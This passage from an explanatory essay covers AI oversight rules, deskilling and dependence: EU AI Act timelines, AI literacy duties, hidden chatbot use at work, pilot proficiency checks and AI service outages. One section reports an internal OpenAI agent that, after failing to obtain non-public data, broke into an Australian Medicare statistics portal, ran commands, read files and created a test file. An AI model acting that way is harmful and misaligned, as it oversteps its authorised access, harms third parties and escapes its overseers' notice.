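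The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets its strictest requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI for recruitment, marking exams and credit scoring, and AI built into certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The Act's main provision on oversight, *Article 14* (European Commission), requires providers to design these systems so that people can supervise them effectively. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system safely.

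Providers must also enable supervisors to "remain aware" of automation bias, the only cognitive bias the Act names. This is a modest requirement, which a provider might try to meet with a warning on the screen and a paragraph in the manual. The obstacles in the meal experiment, by contrast, made people more likely to notice the AI's mistakes.

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watch list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although national or EU law can waive this for police and border control.

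None of these duties applies yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first was due. The European Commission had proposed a delay partly because the technical standards companies would need weren't ready. The Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the new dates, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows the one-year postponement for products.

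| High-risk AI | Duties originally began | Duties now begin |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Medical-device law already covers colonoscopy AI, but the AI Act's oversight duties won't apply to it until more than six years after the four Polish centres began using it. Those duties may also be lighter than planned, because the Omnibus lets the Commission limit them where product-safety law already gives equivalent protection, as Osborne Clarke's text shows.

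Even if fully applied, Article 14 wouldn't require a hospital to check how well its doctors work without the AI. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training. A strict regulator might interpret "competence" to include the ability to judge the output unaided, but the Act doesn't specify a test for this.

One related duty has applied since February 2025. Article 4 deals with AI literacy, which the Act defines as the skills, knowledge and understanding people need to use AI in an informed way and recognise its risks. It covers every organisation that provides or uses AI in its work, not just those with high-risk systems. The Omnibus weakened it:

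| | What organisations must do |
|---|---|
| Before July 2026 | Take measures to ensure, as best they can, a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among staff |
| Since July 2026 | Take measures to "support the development" of staff's AI literacy, with no specific level guaranteed for anyone |

The change is smaller than it looks. The European Commission had already said in *AI Literacy*, a set of questions and answers from 2025, that employers needn't measure what their staff know about AI. The duty also still has some force. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says in *AI literacy* that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of an organisation's duty of care, particularly if someone is harmed.

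### Chatbots the employer doesn't know about

In 2024 the information commissioner of the Australian state of Victoria reported on a child protection worker who had used ChatGPT to help write a report for a court. The court report presented a doll that featured in allegations of abuse as evidence that the parents were providing suitable toys. Someone who had thought through the evidence themselves would have been very unlikely to make this mistake, though the commissioner found that it hadn't changed the outcome of the case.

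The worker's department had given its staff no specific training or guidance on such tools. Nearly 900 of its employees, about 13 per cent, had visited the ChatGPT website in the second half of 2023. Some visits were probably harmless or made out of curiosity, so we can't infer from this figure how many people used it for casework. The commissioner ordered the department to block ChatGPT and several similar services for child protection staff.

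Such use extends beyond one department. In a 2025 survey of 47 countries by Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, with the accounting firm KPMG, more than half of the employees who used AI admitted they had concealed it. The true share could be higher, because people may under-report what they hide.

People who use AI secretly also hide their dependence on it. If Mara, the trainee translator, secretly uses a chatbot, her manager will mistake its skill for hers and may give her work she can't check. Blocking the website won't necessarily stop her, since she can use her phone.

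The AI Act covers some of this use. According to the Commission's answers, a company whose staff use ChatGPT to translate or write advertisements must tell them about risks such as invented facts. The company's duties are less clear when it doesn't know about the chatbot, because the Act puts duties on organisations that use AI "under their authority". Under the Act, an organisation that uses a general system for a high-risk purpose, such as ranking job applicants, also takes on the duties of a provider. That rule will be hard to enforce if a manager does the ranking in a private account.

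Employers might learn more if staff could admit to using AI without being punished. Someone who expects to lose her job for using a chatbot won't ask for training in how to check its answers.

### Does any rule measure unaided skill?

Aviation regulators require pilots to show that they can still do part of the job without automation, though the regulators had autopilots in mind, not AI. In the standard proficiency check, American airline pilots must fly an instrument approach by hand with one engine simulated as failed. Since 2019, American airlines have also had to train pilots to fly departures and arrivals by hand.

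Regulators are less demanding about ordinary flights. In 2016 the inspector general of the US Department of Transportation found that the Federal Aviation Administration couldn't say how often airline pilots flew by hand. In 2022 the agency advised airlines to give pilots opportunities to fly by hand but set no minimum number of hours. The tests also cover only some of the mental tasks that Casner's pilots did badly.

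Medicine tests doctors' unaided skill mostly at the start of their careers, in licensing exams that they usually take without AI. The American guidance on decision-support software regulates the product and doesn't require anyone to retest the unaided skill of doctors who have used it for years. The European rules on oversight and AI literacy don't require this either.

An AI literacy test wouldn't fill the gap, because a translator could explain why chatbots invent facts and still be unable to spot a wrong clause in a contract. Even for AI literacy, the think tank called interface finds no published evidence that any training programme achieves what Article 4 requires. It wants requirements based on each worker's role and a way to measure whether workers meet them. This approach could be extended to cover work done without AI.

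China addresses dependence more directly, but its focus is emotional attachment. Its rules on human-like AI services, such as chatbot companions, took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft that regulators published in December 2025 barred providers from designing these services to replace social contact or create addiction, and required them to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. These measures aren't designed to help a programmer who can no longer find her own mistakes, and a reminder to take a break would do little for her.

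The lack of rules may influence what AI developers study. For *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of some 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025. They found ten on threats to cognition and mental health, and none on deskilling. They suggest that companies attend first to risks the law covers, but this explanation rests partly on their own impressions. Their main search left out journals in psychology, education and medicine, where researchers publish much of the work on skill, so the figures are evidence of neglect only among technical AI researchers.

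### Depending on the supplier

A translator who uses a chatbot depends on a company that can suffer an outage, retire the model or stop serving her, whereas she can keep using a dictionary on her shelf even if its publisher closes. A service that works 99.5 per cent of the time is down for about 44 hours a year.

An outage also affects all of a service's users at once. A translator who mislays her dictionary can borrow a colleague's, but when the office's AI service fails, all the translators lose it together. *AI Deskilling*, a blog post from Planet Earth and Beyond, repeats a Business Insider report that programmers found their work considerably harder during an outage of Claude. The report is anecdotal, and harder work doesn't in itself show a loss of skill.

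Italy provides better evidence about a suspended service. ChatGPT was unavailable there for about four weeks in spring 2023 after the data protection authority objected to how OpenAI handled personal data. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used records of more than 36,000 GitHub users to compare programmers in Italy with those in other European countries. Experienced programmers became less productive at routine tasks, whereas less experienced ones briefly produced more and better code. Depending on ChatGPT had therefore not made the beginners helpless. However, some people got round the block, and ChatGPT was only four months old, so a similar suspension now might have very different effects.

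In February 2026 OpenAI retired GPT-4o, an older model, from ChatGPT with about two weeks' notice. The company said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day, but ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that was several hundred thousand people. Some protested that they were losing a companion or a way of working they had built around how the model responded. OpenAI had withdrawn the same model in August 2025 and restored it for paying customers within days after complaints. After the 2026 retirement, users could switch to a newer model, so they did not lose AI help altogether. The change was probably a minor nuisance for someone who wanted help with a spreadsheet, but it could be much worse for someone who had confided in the old model every night.

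Few rules protect people from such losses. One exception is the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which since January 2025 has required banks and other financial firms to plan how they would leave the technology suppliers that support their critical work. Such a plan helps when one supplier fails, but it doesn't ensure that anyone at the firm could do the work while the new service is being set up.

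### The agent on the Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent working on a request for public spending statistics broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. This may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from documents that a minister released to parliament in November:

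1. The agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, tried to get non-public data from another Australian health agency and failed.
2. It then went to the Medicare statistics portal and found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public page, with no account or password.
3. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file on the server.

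In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles describes the impact as relatively minor. The portal was an old system that held aggregate data, and OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

The case still shows why checking the answer may not be enough. With a tool, the researcher would have visited the portal herself, seen that it refused her request, and either stopped or applied for access. An agent could bring her accurate figures without showing how it got them. To find out, she would need a record of its actions and enough technical knowledge to understand it, which is different from knowing about health spending. The agent's mistake also affected people who had never chosen to use it.

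No one told those people for a long time. OpenAI found the breach in a later review of billions of training and evaluation runs, and had documented it by 12 August. It emailed the agency that runs the portal on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff noticed it about 36 hours later, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office knew. The government's monitoring was also at fault, because it hadn't detected the breach.

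Existing law fits such a case badly. Australia's main unauthorised-access offence requires a person who intended the access and knew it was unauthorised, and OpenAI says its models did things it never intended. If the portal had belonged to an EU country, the AI Act might not have helped much either. The Act excludes research and testing before a system goes on the market, except for testing "in real world conditions". Running an internal agent on the live internet seems to fall under that exception, though lawyers could argue about whether this run tested the system for its intended purpose, as the Act's definition requires.

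The Act does apply to some models earlier. According to the European Commission, companies must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. The duties might lead a company to supervise its internal agents better, but they give website owners no direct remedy.

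Australia's government set up a taskforce and plans AI safety legislation for 2027. A duty to notify the owner of an affected system within days would address the clearest failure in this case, without anyone first having to decide whether the product was a tool or an agent.

### The case against more rules

More regulation could deprive people of AI that helps them. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) describes the new American guidance as an effort to get useful products to market faster and encourage their use. Adenoma detection rose by 4.2 percentage points at the American veterans' hospitals that received colonoscopy AI, so delaying the devices could mean missing adenomas in about 4,200 of every 100,000 patients.

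The benefit could outweigh a real loss of skill. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 4.2 per cent more of their patients when the AI is on and, as in Poland, in 6 per cent fewer when it is off, both measured in percentage points. If it is off for a share *q* of examinations, the devices do more good than harm as long as

4.2(1 − *q*) > 6*q*

which means that *q* must be below about 41 per cent. The two figures come from very different hospitals, so this is only an illustration, but most hospitals that buy such a device could presumably keep it on more often than that. The cap on AI's accuracy that some economists have proposed would give up part of this benefit.

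Opponents can also fairly say that regulators have weak evidence. Cooley complains that the FDA still supports its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 article from an aeronautics institute. The agency could have cited better evidence, such as the meal experiment, in which people did far worse after seeing a wrong suggestion than with no AI. The evidence that professionals lose established skills is much less settled, as the conflicting colonoscopy studies show.

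Requiring human oversight can even make results worse. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, when the AI was better than the people, those who worked with it did worse than the AI alone. Johannes Walter, a researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, warns that too many people see oversight as a panacea and stop worrying once a human is involved. A company may then hire someone who can't judge the decisions she approves, mainly so it can say it has complied.

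These objections are strongest against rules that delay products or require a human to approve every decision. They apply less to a rule that tests a product's users without restricting the product. A half-day test takes up about 0.2 per cent of a 220-day working year. Such a test would be excessive for most office work, and a small firm might struggle to design one. It makes more sense for jobs in which a mistake could seriously harm someone else, such as flying a plane.

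The test's content should depend on how people use the AI. Doctors who sometimes work without it need to show that they can still find growths unaided. If the AI is almost always on, it may be more useful to plant errors in its output and count how many the staff catch.
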